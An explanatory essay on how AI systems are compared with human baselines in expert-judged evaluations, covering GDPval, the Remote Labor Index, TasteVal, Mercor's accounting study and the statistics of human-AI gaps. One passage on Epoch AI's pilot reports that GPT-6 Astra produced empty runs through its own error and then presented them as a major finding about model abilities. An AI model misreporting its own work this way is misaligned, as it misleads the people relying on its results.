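A computer can check whether a program runs, but an expert has to judge whether a market report is convincing or a research plan is worth funding. A human baseline for such work needs two separate groups of paid experts, one to do the work and one to judge it, because authors recognise their own work and tend to prefer their own approach.

Judging can cost more than the human work, because an evaluator pays for the human work once but pays judges again for every new AI system. Suppose a test has 220 tasks, each of which takes seven hours to do and an hour to judge. If three judges look at each result and everyone earns $100 an hour, the human work costs $154,000 and the judging costs $66,000 per AI system. By the third system, the judging has cost $198,000. Developers who test many versions of a model are therefore tempted to use a language model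 as the judge, but experts then have to check the model's judgments.

### Blind comparison and rubrics

In a blind comparison, judges choose between a person's work and an AI system's, or call a tie, without knowing which is which. They don't have to agree in advance on what makes the work good, and they can react to faults that nobody predicted. But a win shows only that one piece was better than the other, and both could be unusable.

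With a rubric, judges mark each piece of work separately against criteria such as whether a forecast states its assumptions, so the results show where each piece fell short. But a rubric covers only what its writers thought of, so a report could meet 18 of 20 criteria and still contain a mistake that makes it worthless.

Evaluators can combine the two methods. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues set the language model Llama 3.1 against 20 experienced debaters in 100 debates. Five raters decided who had won each anonymised debate and gave scores from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions. Testing this one model, which is now long out of date, took 500 assessments.

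Judges can sometimes tell where a piece of work came from even when the names are hidden. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) concealed the source of each argument but found that it was often obvious when a language model had written it. A judge who dislikes AI prose, or admires its polish, may then favour one side. Evaluators can ask judges to guess the source after each verdict and check whether the AI does better when judges think a person wrote its work.

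### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced OpenAI's test of professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. For each task, the writer also supplied a finished piece, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal brief, which took about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation compared this piece with an AI's version without knowing which was which. In the first results, from 220 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons, while GPT-5 won or tied 38.8%. By 2026, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 had reached about 86%.

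The Remote Labor Index (2025), from the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and game design. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, who supplied the client's brief, their source files and the finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raised the averages to about 29 hours and $633. Judges compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. These agents are more than a year old, so the results describe AI in late 2025 rather than current systems.

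GPT-5 scored 38.8% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, in results a few weeks apart. Part of the gap comes from the work, since the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index were longer and often called for video, sound or three-dimensional models. The standards also differ. A model wins in GDPval if a judge prefers its work to the professional's or thinks the two equally good. To succeed on the Remote Labor Index, it has to deliver a complete project that a client would pay for. The GDPval score therefore does not mean that GPT-5 could handle four in ten freelance projects like these.

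### When judges disagree

Two experts who judged the same GDPval comparison agreed about 71% of the time. Suppose that each comparison has a right answer, that there are no ties and that each judge independently finds the right answer with probability q. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

This gives a q of about 0.82, so each judge would be wrong on nearly one comparison in five. Such errors pull every score towards 50%. A model whose work was better in 70% of comparisons would win about 63%, and one whose work was always better would win only 82%. The recent scores of about 86% are above that limit, so the assumptions can't be exactly right. Ties count in the model's favour, and judges probably agree more often when one piece is much better than the other.

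Using the majority verdict of three such judges would raise the share of correct verdicts from 82% to about 92%, but only if the judges make different mistakes. If confident writing impresses most judges, it will usually impress at least two of the three.

Judges sometimes disagree because they have different preferences, not because one of them made a mistake. One editor may want a short report and another may want all the evidence. The win rate then measures the share of readers who prefer the AI's version, and adding judges only makes that estimate more precise.

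High agreement can also be misleading. Judges on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work they saw had failed. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree almost as often:

0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 94%

Many of the failures were easy to recognise, such as missing files or plainly amateurish work, so the judges were probably right to reject them. The agreement rate is weak evidence of how the judges would handle borderline work, which will become more common as agents improve.

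### METR's judgment tasks

Kinniment and colleagues included two judgment tasks in METR's November 2026 update: designing evaluations of AI and scoring philosophical arguments. The tasks use different methods to compare models with people.

METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. But Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can pass METR's bar even if its staff wouldn't use it.

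This task compares the models' proposals with the professional standard of METR's staff. Newsroom America mentions no human designs that went through the same scoring. Without them, it's hard to know how demanding the standard is, because many ideas from experienced researchers also fail. METR could find out by mixing old proposals from its own staff with the models' proposals and removing the names. The staff would still have an advantage over a model that was equally good at designing evaluations in general, because they know what METR already has and what it needs.

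People and models both rate how good the philosophical arguments are. For this, METR probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), the dataset that Cooper and colleagues describe. METR (2026) had used LMCA to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September. To test Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used both LMCA and Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

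Each item in LMCA is a short text that takes a position, with one or more critiques of it. Experts rate each critique on seven scales, including how central its target is to the position, how strongly it attacks that target and how good it is overall. Rating a short item takes about 5 to 15 minutes. Experts can judge a critique without knowing whether the position is true. For example, they can see that an objection to utilitarianism about infinite populations is irrelevant to a text that discusses only finite ones.

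Experts can disagree even when they use a detailed rubric. Four experts rated a critique of approval voting, a system in which people can vote for several candidates. Their scores for its strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores were all between 0.27 and 0.35. The expert who gave the highest score for strength also rated the critique's target as less central than two of the others did. Raters divide the same critique between strength and centrality in different ways, so Cooper and colleagues multiply the two scores when they evaluate models.

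According to Epoch AI, a model's score on LMCA is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments. The dataset's makers used the agreement among these raters to estimate that the highest achievable score is about 85.

That ceiling is probably too high a standard for one person. Suppose that 85 is what someone would score who knew the true quality of every argument. Most arguments have only one or two expert ratings, so the "average" is often one person's opinion. An equally careful expert would have just as much noise in their own ratings, and would score about:

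0.85 × 0.85 × 100 ≈ 72

A model could therefore score 80, which beats a typical expert but falls short of the ceiling. Newsroom America reports that models fell short of human performance. That would be a more serious weakness if the human score was closer to 72 than to 85.

How Cooper and colleagues collected the arguments also affects the comparison. They deliberately added AI-written critiques on which their best AI judges disagreed, which makes the set harder for models but not necessarily for people. But long critiques by the researchers are nearly always strong and AI-written ones are disproportionately weak, so a model could score higher by recognising who wrote each critique. Cooper, who rated almost every critique in the original set, also reviewed the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest AI judges. This may have corrected some human mistakes, but the human standard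 is therefore not completely independent of AI.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on work that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the rubric criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task to a model.

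Hong and colleagues consider a result of 65% a failure because someone would have to reject or revise every piece. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. One mistake like this can ruin a report that meets most of its other criteria.

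Even a high average can leave a lot of work for people to fix. If a piece has ten criteria and a model meets each with a 95% chance, independently of the others, only 60% of its pieces will be free of faults:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

If each criterion is met 65% of the time, the share of work that meets all of them falls to about 1%. Real criteria are not independent, since a strong piece of work tends to meet many of them together, but the calculation shows why an average rubric score can't be read as the share of jobs that AI can do.

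The comparison again uses an expected standard for humans, not a measured score. Epoch AI expects staff to meet every criterion eventually, but their first drafts may well need revision too. If a typical first draft scored 80%, the models would be much closer to the staff than they appear from the 65% figure. Staff know the organisation's style and history, so their drafts would show what a model has to match to replace them, but not how it compares with a new employee.

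Epoch AI also removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try, and has now partly automated that work. Removing tasks that AI can do keeps the test focused on the remaining work, but it also holds down the average score. If evaluators keep removing such tasks, they should report how many AI has taken over, since the average may stay at 65% even as people have less work to do.

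### One finished piece, the best attempt and the average

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI's work with one professional's finished work for each task. Only successful work gets into the test, so this baseline differs from an average over many attempts. Freelancers who missed a deadline or had their work rejected had no finished project to contribute, so the human success rate on the Remote Labor Index is 100% by definition. Some freelancers may also have improved their work after comments from clients, which the AI agents didn't get.

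With only one human piece per task, an evaluator also can't tell how much professionals differ. To find out, the evaluator could have a second professional do each task and ask judges to compare the two human pieces blind. In GDPval, the second professional would probably lose more often than not, because the first had written the task and knew the job it came from. If the second group won or tied 40% of comparisons, a model that won or tied 48% against the same work would be doing better than they were. When ties count as successes, two equally good professionals would each score above 50%. If they tied in 10% of comparisons, each would score 55%.

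The best of several attempts is a harder target. If n equally able people attempt a task and one more person of the same ability tries it, the newcomer gets the best result with a chance of:

1 / (n + 1)

With three earlier attempts, that is only 25%. The same quality of work can therefore look good or bad depending on what the evaluators compare it with:

| Test | Human side of the comparison | How a typical professional would do |
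|---|---|---|
| GDPval | One piece per task, by the expert who wrote the task | Win or tie about half the time, or less |
| Remote Labor Index | One finished freelance project | Unknown, but succeed less than 100% of the time |
| TasteVal | The best of at least two attempts | Beat the baseline on a third of tasks at most |
| Mercor's accounting study | The average of 12 accountants | Score about 37% |
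| Epoch AI's automation reports | The standard that staff have to meet | Unknown |

### Research taste in TasteVal

TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compares people with AI at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Such comparisons usually require expert judges, because researchers disagree about which experiments are worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn avoided the need for judges by giving every task a numerical outcome. They call the skill "experimental taste" and measure it by how much compute a researcher needs to reach a given result.

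The real tasks are private, but Jaffe and Sherburn describe one they didn't use. The researcher has to choose 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages to train a small language model. The score depends on how well the trained model predicts good text in each language, and all nine count equally. Since the pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, the researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu pages and how strictly to filter the rest.

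The person or model being tested only describes experiments in words, and a separate AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Because Opus 4.8 does this for both people and models, a strong researcher who programs slowly isn't at a disadvantage. Opus 4.8 isn't told whether it's working for a person or a model, but it might still interpret instructions from other Claude models slightly better than instructions from people. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of use on one graphics processor or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

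The 24 researchers had experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to prepare for 4 to 16 hours by reading and writing a short review of the field, knowing the problem only in outline. Few human baselines give people this much preparation. The baseline for each task is the best of at least two human attempts, made without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. Each model's result is the average of its six attempts at each task, so the comparison is between the models' typical work and the best human work.

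The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's processor hours ÷ model's processor hours

The multiplier compares how long the expert and the model took to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. When the two attempts end at different scores, Jaffe and Sherburn use the weaker attempt's final score and count its full 40 hours. This can exaggerate the difference in speed. If the expert reached their final score after 25 hours and then made no progress, a model that reached it in 20 would still have a multiplier of 2, although it was only 1.25 times as fast. When the model has the lower final score, the same rule can make it look slower than it was, because its full 40 hours count even if it stopped improving earlier.

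Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Fable 5.1's multiplier was 1.68 on the seven tasks it didn't refuse, but its interval ran from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may have been worse than the human baseline. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multipliers on them often differ by orders of magnitude.

The 2.30 figure also rests partly on an indirect comparison. Once a model passes the best human score, a direct comparison doesn't measure how far it exceeds that score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared the newest models with the earlier Claude Opus 5.0, then converted the result into a comparison with the experts. If Opus 5.0 were 1.2 times as efficient as the experts and a newer model were twice as efficient as Opus 5.0, the newer model's multiplier would be 2.4.

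The efficiency multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while a measure that compares only final scores doubled every 14.6 months. Models are therefore getting much faster at reaching results that people can reach, but the quality of their final results is rising more slowly. A laboratory short of processors would care about the first trend, and one that needs a better result than anyone has achieved would care more about the second.

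The records of the attempts show that the strongest researchers were still better at judging whether an improvement was real. They began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. Neither the researchers nor the models produced a fundamentally new method. An AI model classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none that invented a component. It classified all the human submissions as standard methods, or as combinations or modifications of them.

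Numerical scoring makes the comparison objective, but it also makes the work easier than much real research, where nobody supplies a reliable measure of success. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the scoring method from the model on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The human baseline came from people who could see their scores and would probably have done worse without them, so 0.54 is a lower limit on how the model compares with experts under the same conditions.

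TasteVal also gives people and models the problem to solve, so it doesn't test whether they can choose one worth solving. On the other hand, Jaffe and Sherburn think models could do considerably better with the same budget as people, whose attempts cost about 30 times as much. The result is good evidence that the best model can run a well-defined series of experiments more efficiently than a strong researcher, but a laboratory would need other evidence before letting the model set its research agenda.

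### Mercor's twelve accountants

Mercor's October 2026 study used a rubric to grade work with definite answers, so judges had less to disagree about. Twelve licensed accountants averaged about 37% on four month-end exercises, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100%. Barton reports that the accountants' scores ranged from zero to about 90%, and that most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours.

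Barton calls the participants junior accountants, although they had about five and a half years' experience on average. They did roughly as well as the task writers had expected, with an average score between the 30% predicted for a junior accountant and the 55% predicted for a mid-level one.

Mercor simplified the tasks for the accountants but kept some of the traps it had written for AI models. If an accountant overlooks one invoice and the wrong total fails six of ten criteria, the accountant scores 40%, even if every other step was correct. One of the task writers told Mercor that the traps were realistic but that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results".

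Those conditions included working without colleagues or any history with the company. In an ordinary office, someone who closed the same accounts in September would know which invoices tend to arrive late in October, and a manager would probably notice a total that looked wrong.

The same limits apply to the cost per criterion met, which was $10.35 for the accountants and $0.21 for Claude, a ratio of 49 to 1. The accountants' figure is high partly because their score was low. Meeting twice as many criteria in the same time would have halved it. Claude's figure also leaves out the cost of checking its work. At a score of 37%, $10.35 per criterion met is about $3.83 for every criterion in the rubric. If an accountant needed a tenth of the original time to check the AI's table, checking would add $0.38 per criterion, and the ratio would still be about 17 to 1.

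Mercor has a commercial interest in this result too, since a study in which models beat licensed accountants attracts attention to its tests. Barton also argues that benchmarks should move towards work that people can't do, or can't do at a reasonable cost, which would create demand for harder tests of the kind Mercor makes. But Barton states the study's limits, including that the results don't mean accountants are replaceable, and says Mercor considered not publishing the results in case people misread them.

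Claude Opus 5 very likely did better than these accountants on these exercises. The gap is far too large for a few marking errors to explain, and even the best accountant in the study did worse than the leading models. An accounting firm could reasonably use the result to justify trying AI on month-end tables, provided that the files were complete and an accountant checked the output. The result is not enough to decide how many accountants to employ. For that, the firm would need to compare accountants who know the client and have their usual colleagues and software with an AI system that has the same records and must ask for whatever is missing.

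## Testing whether a difference between people and AI is real

Many published gaps between people and AI are only a few points wide, unlike the 63-point gap in Mercor's accounting study, so different people or questions might have reversed them.

On SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning that includes many trick questions, nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The test's website stated that they outperformed every AI model tested, including the best one, Claude Fable, which scored 81.9%, but that statement is now crossed out.

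### An interval for the human score

Nine other people would have had a different average. The standard error measures how much such averages typically vary:

standard error = s ÷ √n

Here n is the number of people and s is the standard deviation of their scores, which measures how far a person's score typically is from the average. A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. For nine people the multiplier is 2.31, because nine scores give only a rough estimate of s.

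The SimpleBench website doesn't give s. If it was 10 points, the interval is:

83.7 ± 2.31 × 10 ÷ √9 = 83.7 ± 7.7

The average for people like these could therefore be from about 76% to 91%. Claude Fable's 81.9% is well inside that range, so the result doesn't show whether the people or the model did better.

Ten points is probably not far off. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page from a browser company that labels its own figures unverified, reports that each person answered 25 randomly chosen questions. Even if all nine people were equally able, luck with 25 questions would give their scores a standard deviation of:

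√(0.837 × 0.163 ÷ 25) ≈ 7.4 points

With that smaller spread, the interval would still run from 78% to 89%.

Tabbit also lists scores from September 2026, when Claude Fable 5.1 had 86.6%. That is above the human average but inside both intervals. SimpleBench was right to cross out the claim that people do better, but nine people aren't enough to support the opposite claim. Nine were enough for an early comparison with OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored only 41.7%. By November 2025, when SimpleBench listed Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the best model with 76.4%, it was already uncertain whether people did better than the best model.

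### An interval for the gap

The AI score is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* explains that each model answers 213 questions five times and receives its average score. Another 213 questions of the same kind would have produced a slightly different result, with a standard error of up to:

√(0.819 × 0.181 ÷ 213) ≈ 2.6 points

The standard error of the gap combines those of the two scores:

√(3.3² + 2.6²) ≈ 4.2 points

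The people led Claude Fable by 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from about 7 points in Claude Fable's favour to about 11 points in the people's favour. Evaluators should report this interval for the difference instead of checking whether the two scores' intervals overlap, because those can overlap a little even when the difference is statistically significant.

To plan a study, evaluators can work backwards from the smallest gap that matters to them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two AI models that also works for people. In simplified form, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of d points is:

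n = (2.8 × s ÷ d)²

If s is 10 points, detecting a five-point gap takes about 31 people and detecting a two-point gap takes 196. Testing 196 people is affordable when the test covers everyday reasoning. If 25 questions take half an hour, paying them $15 an hour would cost about $1,500.

This calculation treats the AI's score as exact, which is reasonable only if the claim is about these 213 questions. A claim about everyday reasoning in general also needs enough questions. The same formula applies, but s now measures how much the gap varies from question to question. In an example from Miller, two systems' success rates on individual questions are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and have a correlation of 0.5. The gap then has a standard deviation of about 29 points, and detecting a two-point difference takes about 1,600 questions. (Miller gives 969 questions for a three-point difference, but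 this is an arithmetic slip, and the stated assumptions give about 730.) On the same assumptions, a test with SimpleBench's 213 questions could reliably detect only gaps of about 5.5 points or more, however many people took it.

### Why 225 answers are not 225 people

If each of the nine people answered 25 questions, SimpleBench has 225 human answers. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points instead of 3.3. The 2.5 figure is too small, because someone who is good at spotting trick questions will probably spot most of them. After a person's first 20 answers, their next five add little information about how other people would do.

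Statisticians call a group of related answers a cluster. When every person answers m questions, clustering multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. With 25 answers per person, even a correlation of 0.035 increases the variance by 84%, enough to raise 2.5 points to about 3.3. Questions can form clusters too. Miller describes DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. For the AI model in that example, allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

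Asking each person more questions reduces the error due to luck with the questions, but not the error due to differences in people's abilities. In the SimpleBench example, a standard deviation of 10 points in people's scores implies a standard deviation of about 6.7 points in their underlying abilities, and the rest is luck. If nine people each answered 1,000 questions, their average score would still have a standard error of at least 2.2 points.

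When everyone answers the same set, both people and questions contribute to the error. Roughly:

standard error = √(a² ÷ P + b² ÷ Q)

P is the number of people, Q is the number of questions, a is how much people differ in ability, and b is how much questions differ in difficulty. Recruiting more people reduces only the first term. Even if Mercor had tested 1,000 accountants, it would have known how they did on only four exercises.

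Evaluators who don't want to estimate a and b can use resampling. They draw a new group of people from the original group, allowing repeats, and a new set of questions in the same way. They recalculate the gap between people and AI, repeat the process several thousand times and take the range covering the middle 95% of the gaps. This works poorly with only four questions or nine people, since the new samples can contain only the people and questions in the original ones. Estimates of how long people take need a separate margin of error, since most tasks have only a few successful attempts.

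### Giving both sides the same items

When people and AI answer different questions, one side may simply get an easier set. Giving both sides the same items removes this problem and usually makes the gap more precise, because a hard question lowers both scores. Miller gives the standard error of the gap for such a paired comparison as:

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores, and r is the correlation between the scores across questions. If each standard error is 3 points, the gap has a standard error of 4.2 points when people and the AI answer unrelated questions. If they answer the same questions and r is 0.5, it falls to 3 points. Achieving the same reduction with unrelated questions would take twice as much data.

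The improvement may be smaller when comparing people with AI than when comparing two AI models, because people and AI often find different questions hard. Of the 960 questions Kang and colleagues used, each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 that most people got wrong, even in the viewing conditions that suited people best. Evaluators should therefore calculate r from their own data. They should also publish the results for each question so that other researchers can make a paired comparison with a new model.

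People and AI also have to be tested in the same format. When Kang and colleagues replaced two answer options with the original two to five, people's scores fell by 16 to 21 points. Part of this drop comes from guessing, since a blind guess is right half the time with two options but only about a quarter of the time with the original set.

Confidence intervals don't account for differences in test conditions. On V*, a test that asks about small details in large images, the published human score was 98.95%. Kang and colleagues measured 60.6% on a sample of the questions, even though each had only two options, probably because people couldn't make out some details on a screen that didn't let them zoom in. Testing a thousand more people on the same screen would have made the estimate very precise, but it wouldn't have shown how well people do when they can zoom in.

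### Mistakes in the answer key

A test-taker who answers everything correctly still loses marks wherever the answer key is wrong. If 5% of the official answers are mistaken, a perfect score becomes 95%. For a test with k options per question, and mistakes that favour neither side, the measured score is roughly:

q(1 − e) + (1 − q) × e ÷ (k − 1)

Here q is the test-taker's true accuracy and e is the share of wrong answers in the key. With six options and 5% of the key wrong, true scores of 100% and 84% become measured scores of 95% and 80%. The gap only shrinks from 16 points to 15, so random mistakes in the key have little effect on a comparison until a system scores close to the maximum.

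Mistakes in an answer key do more harm when the people taking the test make the same mistakes as the people who wrote it. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of the questions and an AI system is always right. A group of people answer 90% of the correctly marked questions correctly and always give the key's wrong answer on the rest. The AI scores 95% and the people score 90.5%, a gap of 4.5 points. Their true accuracies are 100% and 85.5%, so the faulty key reduces the AI's measured lead by ten points. When experts judge the work, their disagreements can distort a comparison in similar ways.

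Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, found mistakes in the answer key to a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied both the problems and the solutions. At first, GPT-6 Astra appeared to have got several problems wrong. When the researchers consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in each of these cases the corrected solution matched Astra's answer. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. With only 50 problems, each correct answer marked wrong because of a mistake in the key lowers the score by two percentage points, so four such mistakes would have reduced Astra's score from 98% to 90%.

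Re-examining only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but never lower it, so evaluators should also check a random sample of the answers marked right. The checker should not know whether each answer came from a person or an AI system. Checking answers marked right matters less for *TheoPhysEval* than for a multiple-choice test, because its answers are numbers or expressions that are hard to guess. If a specialist and an AI system reach the same answer separately, it is probably right, unless both relied on the same faulty paper.

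### Average accuracy and reliability

Two systems can have the same average and be very different to work with. Suppose each gets 90% of questions right. One always fails the same tenth of the questions, while the other has a 10% chance of failing any question on any try. If each system tries every question four times, the first gets 90% of the questions right on all four tries, and the second gets only about 66%. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first system but has to check everything the second one produces.

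*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, measures this kind of reliability with 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that differ in wording, objects or layout. The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. The highest score for consistency was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

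Much of the fall is expected when all four tries must succeed. If the tries are independent and each has a 97% chance of success, all four succeed 89% of the time, for a person as well as for an AI. The result therefore shows that AI is less reliable than people only if people would do better under the same rule.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that they expected people to find easy. They kept an original question only if reviewers judged it easily solvable with common sense or perception and no specialist knowledge. This judgment doesn't show how often people actually answer the question correctly. The researchers also planned to compare AI errors with human difficulty, but their headline results include no human score to compare with the 85.8%. An original question also had to have been failed by at least one of five AI models at least once in four tries. This filter removed questions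 that those models always got right, but not questions that people sometimes get wrong.

People make mistakes even on very easy items. Kang and colleagues gave 100 online participants eight attention checks each. Eighty-four people passed all eight, and the other 16 failed one or two. The overall pass rate was therefore between 96% and 98%, the same range as the best models' accuracy on Google DeepMind's test. This is a good reason not to assume that people would score 100% on that test, although attention checks are a different task, and people paid to answer hundreds of questions may be less careful than someone reading a sign for their own purposes. To find out, Google DeepMind could have people answer all four versions of each question, spaced out among unrelated questions so that they don't repeat an earlier answer.

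### What the STREAM standard asks for

Readers can check for these problems only if the evaluator publishes enough detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, sets two levels for each item, a minimum and full credit:

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications, including experts' fields | How the evaluator recruited them, and any likely bias |
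| Human results | A suitable summary, such as the average | A measure of uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the evaluator motivated people, how long they spent on a typical question, and any problems |
| No human baseline | The reason | Supporting details, such as a rough estimate of the cost |
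| Another point of comparison | What it is and how to interpret it | Why it is suitable, and its main uncertainties |

The developer has to include all the details of a human baseline in its model report, even if another organisation tested the people. The standard also calls for reporting the uncertainty in the AI results and the number of runs. If a human baseline isn't possible, developers can ask a panel of experts what score would worry them. They can also compare the model with a stronger one, but according to the standard, repeated comparisons of this kind can hide a steady rise in dangerous ability.

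*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports that developers had published before it existed. All three included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but none gave both the human scores and the confidence intervals that readers need to judge the gap between people and the model. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI's report on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

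When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and may have equalled them on the others. However, they point out that the virologists had to select every correct answer, while the model had to select only one, which is much easier. This difference in format can change the conclusion. On the easier version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, but on the harder one o3 led 44% to 35%.

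The standard covers only reporting, so a report can get full credit for describing a poor baseline. For example, it could honestly report the interval for a baseline of only nine people.

### Questions to ask about a published claim

1. Who were the people, how many were there, and does the claim describe that group?
2. Did people and AI attempt the same items, with comparable tools, time and preparation?
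3. How wide is the interval for the gap, allowing for both people and questions?
4. Who checked the answers, and did they check the ones marked right?
5. What happens when the AI system repeats the task?
6. Are the tasks a fair sample of the work that the claim covers?

One claim worth testing in this way is Chandra and colleagues' suggestion that some AI models may already be better than the best human researchers at concrete calculations in theoretical physics, even on specialised topics.

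The human side of the comparison consists of about thirty specialists who wrote the problems and had already solved them, some with help from AI. Nobody else took the test as a baseliner. Many of the specialists had adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers and could reuse their code, while the AI agents had to find the relevant paper and rebuild the method. One specialist needed about a day to adapt an earlier calculation about black holes. Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts would have needed several days before modern AI agents existed. The agents had eight hours for most problems and could use the web, and Astra's attempts cost less than $3 each on average. These differences mostly favoured the specialists, which makes Astra's result more impressive.

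Each agent took the full test only once under each set of conditions. If the 50 problems are a sample of similar problems, Astra's 98% has a 95% interval from about 90% to nearly 100%. This is precise enough to show that Astra can do most such calculations, but not to rank it against Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46. Astra solved every problem that Opus did and three more. If the two were equally good, all three disagreements would favor the same agent a quarter of the time.

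The single run also shows little about reliability. Without web access, Astra solved 46 problems and wrongly rejected two of the others as impossible, but separating the effect of the web from chance would require a repeat under the same conditions. The problems are a fair sample of calculations with a known method and a definite answer, although the organisers mostly invited specialists they knew. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a good question and turning it into a calculation are separate skills.

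The claim is therefore very likely true for breadth. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems, and Astra solved nearly all of them. It is less certain that Astra is more accurate than the best specialist in each subject, because the only evidence about specialists' accuracy is the handful of errors in their original solutions. The researchers could measure that accuracy by giving each problem to a second specialist in the same subject who had not seen the solution. At three eight-hour days per problem and $100 an hour, one attempt at all 50 would cost $120,000 in pay.
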